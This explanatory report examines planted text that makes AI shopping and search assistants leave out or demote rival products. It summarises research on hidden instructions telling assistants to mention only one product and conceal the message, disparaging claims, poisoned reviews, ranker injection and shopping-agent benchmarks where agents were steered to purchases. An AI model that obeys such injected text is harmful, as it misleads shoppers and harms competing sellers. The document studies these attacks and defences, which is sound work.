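# Planted text that makes AI shopping and search assistants leave out rival products

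## How AI assistants choose products and how sellers' text reaches them

An AI assistant is a system that answers a person's question about what to buy or where to look, usually after reading web pages or product listings. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping. Because these systems read what sellers write, sellers have a reason to write for them. *Planted text* is text that someone puts on a page, in a listing or in a review to change what an assistant says or does. It can move the seller's own product up the list, and it can also move a rival's product down or remove it from the answer.

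Many people read those answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that Rufus, the assistant that has since become Alexa for Shopping, had over 300 million customers in 2025.

### From a question to a shortlist

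When a shopper types "find me a good camera", the assistant may first ask about budget or intended use. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a mode that asks such questions, draws on ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and then spends a few minutes collecting prices, specifications and reviews from the internet.

To gather information, the assistant's language model, the component that reads and writes text, writes a query, and an ordinary search engine returns results. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes this process in search assistants such as Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The system fetches pages or listings and gives their text to the model, a step engineers call *retrieval*. The model may receive whole web pages or only the short snippets that a search engine shows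 under each link.

Some of the text comes directly from merchants, who can send OpenAI product feeds, which are data files describing their catalogs. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Target, Sephora and Best Buy among the retailers connected this way, and product data from Shopify shops reaches OpenAI without any work by the merchant. Amazon says its assistant draws on its catalog, customer reviews, customer questions and answers, and the wider web.

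The system then combines all this with the shopper's request. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), a study of how the wording of product pages affects AI rankings, used a simple version of this. It gave some models a single message listing six products and asked for the names in ranked order. Each product had a name, a price, a rating and a description field, which held the shop's description followed directly by seven customer comments. A commercial assistant's message holds more. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the output of each call.

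The model picks a few cameras from this material. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says the factors in the choice include price and description data from merchants and other providers, other third-party content, OpenAI's own policies, and responses the model generates before it considers any new search results, but it gives no formula for combining them. The model can therefore make part of the choice before retrieval, because it already associates certain brands with cameras. The weight of each factor also depends on the request, so price counts for more when a shopper mentions a $30 budget.

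Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, contrast this with older ways of presenting goods. A store manager fills a shelf from a known catalog, and a conventional recommender system ranks items from an inventory. A language model can instead put together a small set of brands as it answers, and the set may change when someone repeats the question. Researchers therefore repeat a request many times and report a *recommendation rate*, the share of runs in which the assistant recommends a given product. Malthouse and colleagues switched web search off, so their account fits recommendations from the model's memory better than those from an assistant reading live pages. In both cases, though, a shopper may never consider a brand that the answer omits, even one that would have suited them well.

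The shopper finally sees a guide to a few cameras, with their main differences and links to shops. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not show every available product. Because there are so many cameras, a missing one has usually been left out for reasons other than planted text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The developer's instructions, the shopper's question and the text of a camera shop's page all enter the same sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process all of it, and that nothing in the architecture separates the instructions from the material they apply to.

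Developers can add labels that mark where a web page begins and ends, or a warning not to obey anything inside it. However, the model has to learn to respect such labels and may fail to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately. Rijo points out that language models have no equivalent, because they receive both instructions and data as text. An honest camera page may say "charge the battery fully before first use", and the model has to infer from context that this is advice to the camera's owner and not an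 order to itself.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits that weakness by placing an instruction in material that the model reads as data, and the model follows it as if it were a command. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, when the known cases involved people typing hostile instructions directly to a model. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form, in which the attacker types nothing into the conversation. Greshake's group studied an assistant that read whatever page its user had open. In the search setting that Nestaas and colleagues describe, the victim doesn't need to open the attacker's page, only to ask a question whose search results include it.

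Developers train models to resist injected instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions in job applications, lists several methods. One reserves special separators for the system's designer and trains the model to take instructions only from the designer's channel. Another, the instruction hierarchy, teaches the model to put the developer's rules above the user's request and both above third-party text. Rijo writes that in the hierarchy "ranking is a preference, not a partition", which seems right, because training can make a model less likely to obey a camera page, but the page's words are still part of the same input. Injected instructions also do not always work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an instruction from a successful attack, so finding one on a page does not show that it changed anyone's answer.

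Planted text also doesn't have to be an instruction. If a page exaggerates one camera's merits or makes a false claim about another, the model can do exactly what the shopper asked and still give a bad recommendation. Nestaas and colleagues treat this as persuasion rather than hijacking, and conclude that a defense that stops prompt injection might not stop it. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide which data to believe.

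### Where the text can go

The most obvious place for a seller to plant text is the product description, because the seller writes it. *Hidden text* is planted text that a machine reads but a person looking at the page does not see. Nestaas and colleagues built a page for a fictional camera that shows visitors a line of ordinary praise and also contains a passage meant only for the model, in white type at font size 1. Software that extracts text from a page can pick it up whatever its color or size. A seller can also place text outside the visible area of the screen or use zero-width characters, which take up no space.

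Sellers can also hide text in a page's underlying code. HTML comments are notes that programmers leave in the code and that browsers do not display. Alt attributes describe images, mainly for people who use screen readers. Rijo lists both as hiding places, along with words drawn into the pixels of an image, which can reach a model that processes images. Whether hidden text reaches an assistant depends on how that assistant converts a page to text. One that discards comments or reads only search snippets will miss much of it.

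Sellers need no such tricks to hide text in metadata, the structured record of a product's name, price and features. Shoppers do not normally see a merchant's product feed, and ChatGPT may replace the merchant's titles and descriptions with simpler ones of its own. The original wording can therefore influence the choice of camera without appearing on the shopper's screen.

Anyone who can post a review can add text to someone else's product listing, including a competitor who gets past the site's checks. Shoppers can see this text if they scroll far enough. But ChatGPT may show its own summary of reviews from public websites, and OpenAI states that it does not verify reviews or ratings. A shopper who reads only the summary won't notice an odd sentence in one of the original reviews.

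A third-party article can sit on a site with no visible connection to the seller. *GEOHunter* (2026) is a study of a commercial network in which a client pays a vendor, the vendor's accounts publish articles on content platforms that assistants retrieve, and the assistants cite those articles when buyers ask questions. Shoppers can read the full text but cannot see who paid for it.

Lastly, sellers' text can reach an assistant through tool descriptions, which most shoppers do not know exist. An assistant can call outside tools, such as a travel agent's booking service, and the model decides when to use each one based on a description written by the tool's provider. Nestaas and colleagues observe that users often cannot see why the model picked one tool over another, so a provider does not need to hide a slanted description.

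### Assistants that recommend and agents that buy

A *shopping agent* is an assistant that also acts, for example by clicking, filling a cart or paying. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, an economic model of AI shopping, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) make a slightly different distinction, based on who selects the product. In "assistance", the system offers a shortlist and the consumer chooses. In "delegation", the system picks one product and the consumer only approves the purchase. For a rival camera maker, who selects the product probably matters more than whether the agent handles payment, because planted text has little left to influence once the shopper has settled on a camera.

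The large services mix these roles, and the mix has changed quickly. ChatGPT is still mainly a recommender. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let US users buy inside the chat (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 it had pulled back, leaving checkout to merchants and concentrating on product discovery. Buying returned on November 13, 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay on a user's behalf, at first only for US Pro subscribers. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. These steps protect the shopper from an unwanted charge but, as Steele describes them, don't include a review of the products the agent passed over.

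Amazon renamed its assistant Rufus as Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026. It writes buying guides and compares products side by side, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), and it can also build carts and automate routine purchases. A related feature, Buy for Me, completes orders on other companies' websites. According to Guo and colleagues, the catalog of outside products behind this feature has more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and tens of millions of those products are eligible for Buy for Me. But Amazon is among the retailers that block shopping agents from their own sites, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

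Meta's Muse researches products and buys them with the user's approval. Google may have gone furthest in removing the shopper's final review before a purchase. *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026), an article on a small news site, describes a feature that automatically buys a product once it meets the shopper's price and brand conditions.

So far, few people let agents do the buying. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe's total for the same period a year earlier was $40 billion. Stripe is only one processor, but for now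 planted text mostly affects recommendations that people read and then act on themselves.

### Search engine optimization and generative engine optimization

Planted text on a web page can affect an assistant only if the assistant retrieves that page. People have long tried to get pages retrieved through search engine optimization, which means shaping a page so that it appears higher in search results. Search engines encourage some techniques, such as descriptive web addresses, and prohibit others, such as stuffing a page with keywords or building networks of sites that exist only to link to one another. *Generative engine optimization* is the newer practice of writing web content so that AI-written answers mention or cite it more often. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), which proposes a common standard for evaluating this practice, cites a 2024 conference paper of that name by Pranjal Aggarwal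 and colleagues. Much of the practice may be no more than clear writing about a product, but it starts to become planted text when the words are meant only for the machine. Search engine optimization aimed almost entirely at raising one's own page. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to push a competitor's page down in ordinary search results, apart from getting links to it removed. But when an assistant writes one answer from several sellers' pages, each seller has a chance to affect what it says about the others.

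## What counts as suppressing a rival, and how it differs from promoting a product

*Promotion* is planted text meant to make an assistant name a product more often or rank it higher. *Suppression* is planted text meant to make an assistant name a rival less often, rank it lower, leave it out or avoid comparing it. The two are hard to separate in practice because when one product takes a place in a list of limited length, rivals lose out even if no text targets them, an effect called *displacement*.

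Other fields make much the same distinction. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of economic research, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) use "effort" for what a contestant does to raise its own chance of winning and "sabotage" for what it does to lower a rival's. Researchers who studied fake ratings in older recommender systems distinguished "push" attacks from "nuke" attacks. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a paper on planting false memories in AI agents, lists "promote own product/brand" and "smear competitor" as separate goals. But the categories can overlap. One of the paper's examples of promotion is a claim that a company's refrigerators beat rival brands at smart home integration, which also counts against the rivals.

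### The sum of recommendation rates

A product's recommendation rate is the share of runs in which the assistant recommends it. The rates of all products therefore add up to the average number of products recommended per run. If that average stays fixed, one product's gain equals the net loss of the others.

Suppose an assistant always lists three cameras. Camera A has a rate of 0.2, B has 0.9, C has 0.8, D has 0.6, and all other cameras together have 0.5. These invented rates add up to 3. A's maker plants text praising A, and A's rate rises to 0.9, so the rivals must lose 0.7 between them. If each rival loses a quarter of its rate, B falls to 0.675 and C to 0.6. If the assistant instead drops the weakest camera from each list, D and the unnamed cameras could bear the whole loss while B keeps its 0.9.

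Now suppose A's maker leaves A's description alone and plants text against B, whose rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1. That frees 0.8 of a place per answer. A could in theory gain all of it and reach 1.0, but the assistant may well replace B with cameras it already recommends often. C can gain only 0.2, because no rate can exceed 1. If D gains 0.3, the minor brands 0.2 and A 0.1, D gains three times as much as A, even though A's maker planted the text. The assistant might also leave B's place empty, in which case the average list shrinks to 2.2 cameras and no camera's rate rises, although A's share of all the places goes from about 7% to 9%.

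| Invented case | A | B | C | D | All others | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any planted text | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A promoted, rivals lose in proportion | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 3.0 |
| B suppressed, other cameras fill its places | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| B suppressed, its places stay empty | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

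A low recommendation rate is not evidence of suppression. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, and every answer listed DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. That left no room for any other brand, including Craftsman and Black+Decker, though nobody had planted text against them. When the researchers described a shopper's needs in the question, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of answers. To show suppression, a researcher has to ask the same question with and without the planted text.

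In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a small test that produced extreme displacement. Shopping agents chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi, and the researchers altered only the image of the least popular pack, adding false promotional cues. Its share of selections rose from 10% to 77%. The favorite fell from 70% to 20% and the remaining pack from 20% to 3%, although the altered image contained nothing against either.

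Real answers vary in length. MediaPost reported in January 2026 on a study by the research firm SparkToro, in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. Some answers had two or three recommendations and others had ten or more. The services seem to differ too. Tech Edition (2025) gives averages of 2.37 brands per query for ChatGPT and 6.02 for Google's AI Overviews, though these figures come from BrightEdge, a company that sells search marketing software. When length varies, the rates at which products are recommended still add up to the average length, but a rival's rate can fall without any other product's rate rising.

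Rates also don't reflect the order of the list. Malthouse and colleagues add a second measure, mean reciprocal rank, which does. A brand scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, or 0 if it is absent, and the scores are averaged over all runs. Planted text that pushed a camera from first place to fifth in every answer would leave its rate at 1 but cut its mean reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.2.

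Suppression and displacement can both leave A higher and B lower, so neither measure alone can tell them apart. In principle, a researcher could do so by asking for a longer list. If B dropped out only because A took its place, B should tend to return when the shopper asks for four cameras instead of three, but if the assistant is following an instruction to omit B, it should stay missing however long the list gets.

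### Who gains when a rival disappears

Economists call the fraction of a brand's lost customers that a particular competitor picks up the *diversion ratio*. For recommendation rates, it is the competitor's gain divided by the target's loss. In the invented case where other cameras fill B's places, the ratio is one eighth for A and three eighths for D. The ratios across all competitors add up to 1 if the list keeps its length, and to less than 1 if some places stay empty.

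*Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) estimates diversion ratios for US over-the-counter painkillers, using more than four thousand television ads from 2001 to 2005. It separates the "push" an ad gives its own brand from the "pull" it exerts on a rival it names. An extra dollar that Advil spent on ads against Tylenol cost Tylenol an estimated $2 in profit. When Aleve spent an extra dollar against Tylenol, Advil gained an estimated 33 cents. An extra dollar that Tylenol spent on praising itself cost its competitors an estimated 3 to 18 cents each. An assistant may divert recommendations quite differently from how television ads divert buyers, but these estimates show that a negative message can do far more damage to its target than ordinary promotion does.

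An attack can help another competitor more than the attacker. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports an experiment during a 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, Italy. Volunteers for one challenger took a positive message to a third of the 55 precincts and a message against the incumbent to another third, and left the rest alone. The negative message raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who had attacked nobody, by 3.7 percentage points. In a separate survey experiment with a fictitious election, the attack barely affected its target and reduced support for the attacker. That backlash depends on voters knowing who made the attack. A seller who hides planted text from shoppers would mostly avoid it, so hidden suppression might be more profitable than open negative advertising.

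Chowdhury and Gürtler find that saboteurs usually target the ablest contestant, because that contestant is the most likely to beat them to the prize. In the camera example, the target would be B. But a saboteur gets a smaller share of the benefit when there are many other contestants, and Galasso and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sabotage declines as the number of contestants grows. A maker in a crowded market may do better to promote its own camera, or to suppress all the others at once.

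Some saboteurs can profit from a rival's lost sales without promoting their own products. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, sent men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into canceling their orders. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, these men did not have to promote Patterson's machines. The canceled orders left the customers free to buy from Patterson later.

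### Four forms of suppression

The narrowest form of suppression is an instruction not to mention a named rival product. The seller has to know which product to name, and another competitor may take its place in the assistant's answer. The instruction doesn't need to mention the seller's own product, so if it appears in a review or on an unrelated site, someone who finds it may not be able to tell who benefits.

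A seller can plant an instruction to name only one product without knowing anything about the competition. If the assistant in the camera example always obeyed it, A's rate would rise from 0.2 to 1 and every other rate would fall to 0. A would gain 0.8, its rivals would lose 2.8 between them, and the average answer would shrink from three cameras to one. No other camera would benefit from diversion, because none would be left on the list.

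A third form, an instruction not to compare products, might leave every rate unchanged. The assistant could still list A, B and C but omit the prices and battery figures that would have favored B. Researchers who count only recommendations would miss this, so they would also have to check how often answers compare the cameras and on what points.

*Disparagement* is suppression through a negative statement about a rival, with no instruction to the model. A's maker might write on its own page that B's maker has stopped producing the camera. It can be hard to tell whether such a statement is true. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes the easier question of whether the party making a claim has *standing*, meaning that it is entitled to speak about the claim's subject, whether or not the claim is true. A merchant has standing to state its own price but not to announce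 that a competitor has discontinued a product.

### Hard cases

An instruction to mention only camera A also suppresses its rivals, though it names none of them and its author might call it promotion. The rivals would be left out even if the assistant's list were longer. The camera experiment by Nestaas and colleagues supports this reading. Bing recommended both cameras every time before the attack, so the planted instruction could not raise the rate for the attacker's camera and worked by lowering the rate for the other. Depending on the attacker's goal, the researchers measure success by how often the assistant recommends the attacker's product or how often it fails to recommend a competitor's.

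A visible slogan such as "accept no substitutes" is harder to classify. If the seller wrote it for human readers, it isn't planted text, even if a model takes it literally and leaves out rival products, but it would be if the seller hid it from shoppers. The slogan doesn't seem to be disparagement either. The National Advertising Division's *Genexa Case Decision* (2022), a ruling by a US advertising self-regulator on a children's pain and fever medicine, separates claims that stress a product's own benefit from claims that state or reasonably imply that other products are unsafe. "Accept no substitutes" suggests that the alternatives are worse but makes no specific accusation against them. Still, a seller who knows that assistants read the page may keep the slogan for both audiences, and no one can tell that from the wording. Nestaas and colleagues concede that the line between abusive and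 benign optimization for language models is unclear.

A shop that tells its own chatbot to discuss only what it stocks isn't planting text, because the instruction comes from the chatbot's operator through the channel meant for such instructions. Products the shop doesn't carry will have a rate of 0, as they would if someone had suppressed them, but customers on a shop's website can guess whose chatbot they are using. If the chatbot claimed to have searched the entire market, the shop would be deceiving customers about its own service, not suppressing a rival.

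The definitions are hardest to apply to a planted criterion. Suppose A's maker writes that no serious photographer should buy a camera without a certain lens mount, and only A has that mount. The sentence gives no instruction and makes no claim about B. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their check for standing misses planted criteria, because such criteria aren't about any of the products on offer. If the maker wrote the sentence to get B excluded, its aim makes it suppression, but an honest buying guide could contain the same sentence.

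### Whether suppression harms shoppers more than promotion

There is a fairly simple argument that it does:

1. Suppression takes away an option that the shopper might have chosen, while promotion leaves the other options in view.
2. Promotion leaves something to check. If the assistant repeats false praise of A's battery, the shopper can look up a battery test. A missing camera leaves no statement in the answer to look up.
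3. The injured party is absent. B's maker doesn't see the conversation and can't object, and the shopper won't complain about losing a camera they never heard of.
4. So, for the same change in recommendation rates, suppression does shoppers more harm and takes longer to correct.

When a list has a fixed number of places, promoting one product can push out another. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models about ten product descriptions and asked for the best five. With ten products and five places, the average recommendation rate is one half whatever the sellers write, so they cannot all gain. The study measured position in the list instead of recommendation rates. Most of the rewriting methods it tested achieved little even for a single seller, and the average gain shrank as more sellers used them. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a more severe effect from ordinary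 marketing language. Brands that did not optimize their text got no recommendations once their competitors did, so a shopper would miss them just as if a hidden instruction had removed them.

This objection fully holds when the assistant picks a single product, because naming A then excludes everything else. Promotion and suppression still differ in longer lists. A promoted camera can take only one place per answer, so if the list always has three cameras, the rivals in the example could lose at most 0.8 places between them, compared with 2.8 if the assistant is told to name only A. Suppression can also target B, the camera the assistant would otherwise recommend most, while promotion may push out only a camera that barely made the list.

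The harm also depends on which products the assistant can still recommend. Suppose B is worth 10 points to a shopper, C is worth 9 and A is worth 3. The shopper loses one point if B is suppressed and they buy C instead, but seven if false praise persuades them to buy A. Wang and colleagues note that an injected review can steer an agent to a purchase the user finds acceptable while competing sellers lose out. Suppressing one of several good products probably hurts mostly its maker. An instruction to name only A is worse for the shopper because it removes both B and C.

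The second premise assumes that shoppers check praise, and many may not. It also fits disparagement poorly, because the assistant may repeat the claim that B's maker has stopped production, which the shopper can check on the maker's website. The third premise applies partly to promotion, since the makers of displaced cameras don't see the answer either. But promotion can also harm the person who buys A, and that person has the camera and can return it or write a bad review.

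Some negative statements about rivals help shoppers. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that exposing a politician's lies is a kind of sabotage that voters may find very useful. Likewise, a competing manufacturer could be the first to discover that B's battery overheats, and an assistant that dropped B for that reason would help the shopper. A strict rule based on standing would block this warning along with the false ones, unless the warning also came from someone entitled to give it, such as a safety regulator.

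## Hidden instructions to name or buy only one product

A direct way to test suppression is to hide an instruction on one product's page telling the assistant to mention only that product, then check what happens to the others. Nestaas and colleagues did this in 2024 with two search assistants already in public use. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of how altered web pages affect AI recommendations, credits another 2024 paper with first showing that planted instructions could reorder a conversational search engine's output for an existing brand. But Nestaas and colleagues also recorded what a competing product lost, which much of the later research leaves out.

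### The camera experiments

The researchers filled 50 web pages on their lab's domain with invented cameras, books and news stories, and planted text on some of the pages. These new pages would never rank in an ordinary search, so they told Bing Copilot or Perplexity to look for particular products on that domain and make a recommendation. This kept the fake products away from real shoppers and let the researchers cleanly compare pages with and without planted text. They concede that few real users would phrase a request this way.

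The hidden instructions for the cameras were worded in several ways. One was formatted like a system message, called the camera the best one to buy, and told the model to mention only that camera and not to reveal the message. Another addressed Bing by name and made the same request in ordinary sentences. A third also claimed that the other cameras' pages misrepresented their products.

In most of the camera tests, the researchers counted a camera as recommended when the answer contained a phrase such as "I recommend" followed by its name. They chose this measure because the assistants often summarized every page before recommending anything, so a camera could lose its recommendation and still appear in the answer.

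In the simplest test, Bing chose between two invented cameras, A and B, both of which it had always recommended before the attack. With planted text on A's page, it recommended A 2.5 times as often as B, so B's rate must have fallen to 0.4 or less. (A chart caption in the 2025 conference version says the attack "nearly doubles" A's relative presence, which would put B closer to one half, but the text of that version still gives 2.5.)

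Nestaas and colleagues also tested invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without planted text and 59.4% of the time with it, slightly more often than the real cameras. The conference version of their paper lists 57.9% for the real cameras both with and without the planted text, so these results are not evidence that the real brands lost recommendations.

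Those two identical figures may be one measurement. The 2024 version reports a single rate for the real cameras, and its appendix includes a sample request for three real cameras and four invented ones. A related chart there covers a setting in which three of the four invented cameras had planted text. The 34.0% may therefore belong to the fourth invented camera in the same answers. If so, nobody measured the real brands without an attack.

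Bing rarely followed the instruction exactly. The attacker's camera was the only product in 36% of answers when the planted text closely matched the wording of the user's request, and in between 0% and 9% otherwise. The higher figure may be more relevant, because a seller can probably guess that many people will ask for "the best camera".

Another test used a more natural question. The lab's official website and its page on the code-sharing site GitHub already ranked near the top of search results about the lab. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page that called it the only reliable source on the lab and told assistants to leave out the official site. They then asked each of three models on Perplexity about the lab ten times, and counted the runs in which the model had read the GitHub page.

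GPT-4o repeated the claim in all eight counted runs and never cited the official site. Perplexity's default model also repeated it in all eight of its runs and cited the site once. Claude 3 Opus repeated it in all seven of its runs and cited the site in five, but in four of those five it did so only to warn the user against trusting the site. These are small numbers, but the suppressed page was an ordinary search engine's top result.

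The researchers also planted text in the descriptions of plugins, which are outside tools the assistant can use. Claude 3 Opus selected at most one news plugin per request, and by default it preferred one that claimed to gather stories from many sources. A single-source plugin could override that preference if its description combined an instruction with accusations against the other providers. The requests it gained this way would probably otherwise have gone to the multi-source plugin.

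All of these results describe the systems as they were in early 2024. The researchers reported the weakness to the companies that March, and Nestaas and colleagues write that Microsoft built additional protections. The results also describe attacks by one seller at a time, and the advantage shrinks when several sellers use the same attack.

### An instruction on a separate page

The planted text can be on a different page from the product it favors. In another experiment, Nestaas and colleagues invented several news sites and, on a separate page, planted an instruction telling Bing to report stories only from one of them, the Nachmittag Post. They counted the attack as successful when Bing cited news only from that site.

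This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on a product's own page. It worked best when Bing Copilot read the planted page last, which fits earlier evidence that attacks are more effective near the end of a model's input. A low search ranking could therefore help a seller, as long as the assistant still reads the page. In half of the searches the researchers examined, Bing Copilot read at least one page that Bing's search engine ranked below tenth place.

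The success rate may have been low more because of the size of the task than because of where the instruction was. When the researchers told Bing to drop just one news story, the attack worked about as often as the direct attacks. In a version of the test that promoted or censored an invented bookseller, Perplexity was easier to influence from a separate page than Bing was. A camera maker might therefore have a better chance of removing one strong rival than of clearing the whole list, and it could do so from a page that the answer often doesn't mention.

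### Models that put search results in order

Some search systems use a language model as a *ranker*, which orders the retrieved documents before any other step. An instruction that works on a ranker could keep a rival's page from reaching the model that writes the answer. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how rankers respond to plain instructions, without an automatic search for effective wording.

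The researchers first asked a model to pick the most relevant of two or four passages. They then added an instruction to a passage it had not picked, and asked again. Some instructions told the model to output that passage as its answer, while others redefined what counted as relevant. GPT-4.1-mini switched to the altered passage more than 96% of the time with either kind of instruction, and Llama-3.3-70B did so more than 99% of the time.

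The wording mattered more for some smaller models. When Qwen3-8B compared two passages, an instruction to output the altered one worked about 96% of the time, but a new definition of relevance worked only about 8% of the time. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. Exceptions included the smallest Qwen3 model, on which one type of attack worked almost every time.

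The attack rarely worked on two Flan-T5 models, succeeding about 3% of the time on average. These models have an *encoder-decoder* design, in which one part of the network reads the entire input before another writes the output. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design, or the way Flan-T5 was trained, may protect it. However, even without an attack, the models couldn't produce a valid ranked list with the prompt the researchers used, so switching to them isn't a ready-made defense.

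When a model chooses between two passages, it necessarily rejects one. The researchers also measured losses in a more realistic search, where models reordered the top 100 documents. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.73 on clean documents and 0.07 under the most damaging attack, so irrelevant documents had pushed nearly all the relevant ones out of the top ten. But the researchers had planted instructions in every irrelevant document, far more than one seller could normally do, and they used general search questions rather than product comparisons.

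### Agents that choose and pay

A hidden instruction that succeeds against a shopping agent can lead to a purchase. Wang and colleagues built the StakeBench benchmark to measure this in a working replica of an online store. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each running on either GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5-Flash. They planted the text in reviews, ratings and product metadata, which ordinary reviewers and sellers can write.

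The benchmark has 22 attack templates, each covering 12 product categories, for 264 cases. The researchers ran every case three times on each of the four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 attacked runs. Thirteen of the templates use indirect prompt injection, so 1,872 runs tested attack text on the store's pages. In the other runs, the attack was in the user's message, where a seller normally can't put it.

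A model's resistance to indirect injection depends partly on the agent software running it. On NanoBrowser, injection succeeded in 41.67% of runs with GPT-5 and 68.59% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. On BrowserUse, the rates for the two models were almost the same, at 52.99% and 53.85%.

Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often, in 59.95% of runs on NanoBrowser and 56.71% on BrowserUse, compared with about 50% for attacks aimed at users. These rates are limited evidence that planted text hurts rivals, because the seller category covers distorted reviews, manipulated ratings, canceled orders and inflated orders, and does not measure whether the agent left a rival out of a comparison.

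The closest test to this subject, in the category of harm to users, covers induced purchases, where planted text steers the agent to a product the attacker prefers. When that product was the same type as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 79.17% of runs on NanoBrowser and 70.83% on BrowserUse. When it was a different type, the rates fell to 27.78% and 30.56%. This is bad for competing sellers, because a camera maker trying to divert a camera purchase would be promoting the same type of product. The agent usually completed the user's task despite the attack.

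Many of the failed attacks may have failed because the agent never reached the planted text. In one set of induced-purchase tests on BrowserUse, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began on the store's homepage and in 97.2% of runs that began at the planted text. After inspecting the runs, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to agents that made mistakes before reaching the text. They expect more reliable agents to reach it more often, which could make those agents easier to attack. That assumes newer models are no better at resisting the text once they read it, which the experiment didn't test.

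*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The customers wanted a Mexican meal or a contractor, and their agents searched, asked questions and paid. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The basic injection was an instruction to customers' agents to always choose one business. The "strong" version combined invented emergencies at competing businesses with an instruction not to contact those businesses, so it counts as suppression even under a narrow definition.

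The models varied widely:

| Customer's model | Response to the two injections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mostly resisted, with some weakness to the strong version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Often sent all payments to the manipulating business |
| Qwen3-14B | Rarely managed to pay anyone, so its results are hard to interpret |

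Businesses in this market could also lose customers without any planted text. Agents favored the first business to send a proposal, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues found no other competitive factor with an effect this large. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very hard to manipulate.

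### Tests on newer models

Two studies from mid-2026 tested whether newer models still follow instructions on web pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the first search result with a page that looked harmless in a browser but contained hidden text favoring a particular product or service, and checked whether the model recommended that product or service.

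Hidden instructions almost never worked. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on average, or about two of 572, one on each of two Gemini Flash models. The researchers also tried hidden text that made claims without giving instructions, in the same places on the same pages. This text succeeded in 2.4% of cases on average and up to 18.2% on the most vulnerable model.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, gave the attacker more chances. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours, and saved the real web pages that each model retrieved. They then edited one page, gave the model the same pages again, and checked whether a chosen business ranked first. If it didn't, another AI model read the answer and revised the edit, up to 20 times. With the original pages, the chosen business never ranked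 first in 160 runs.

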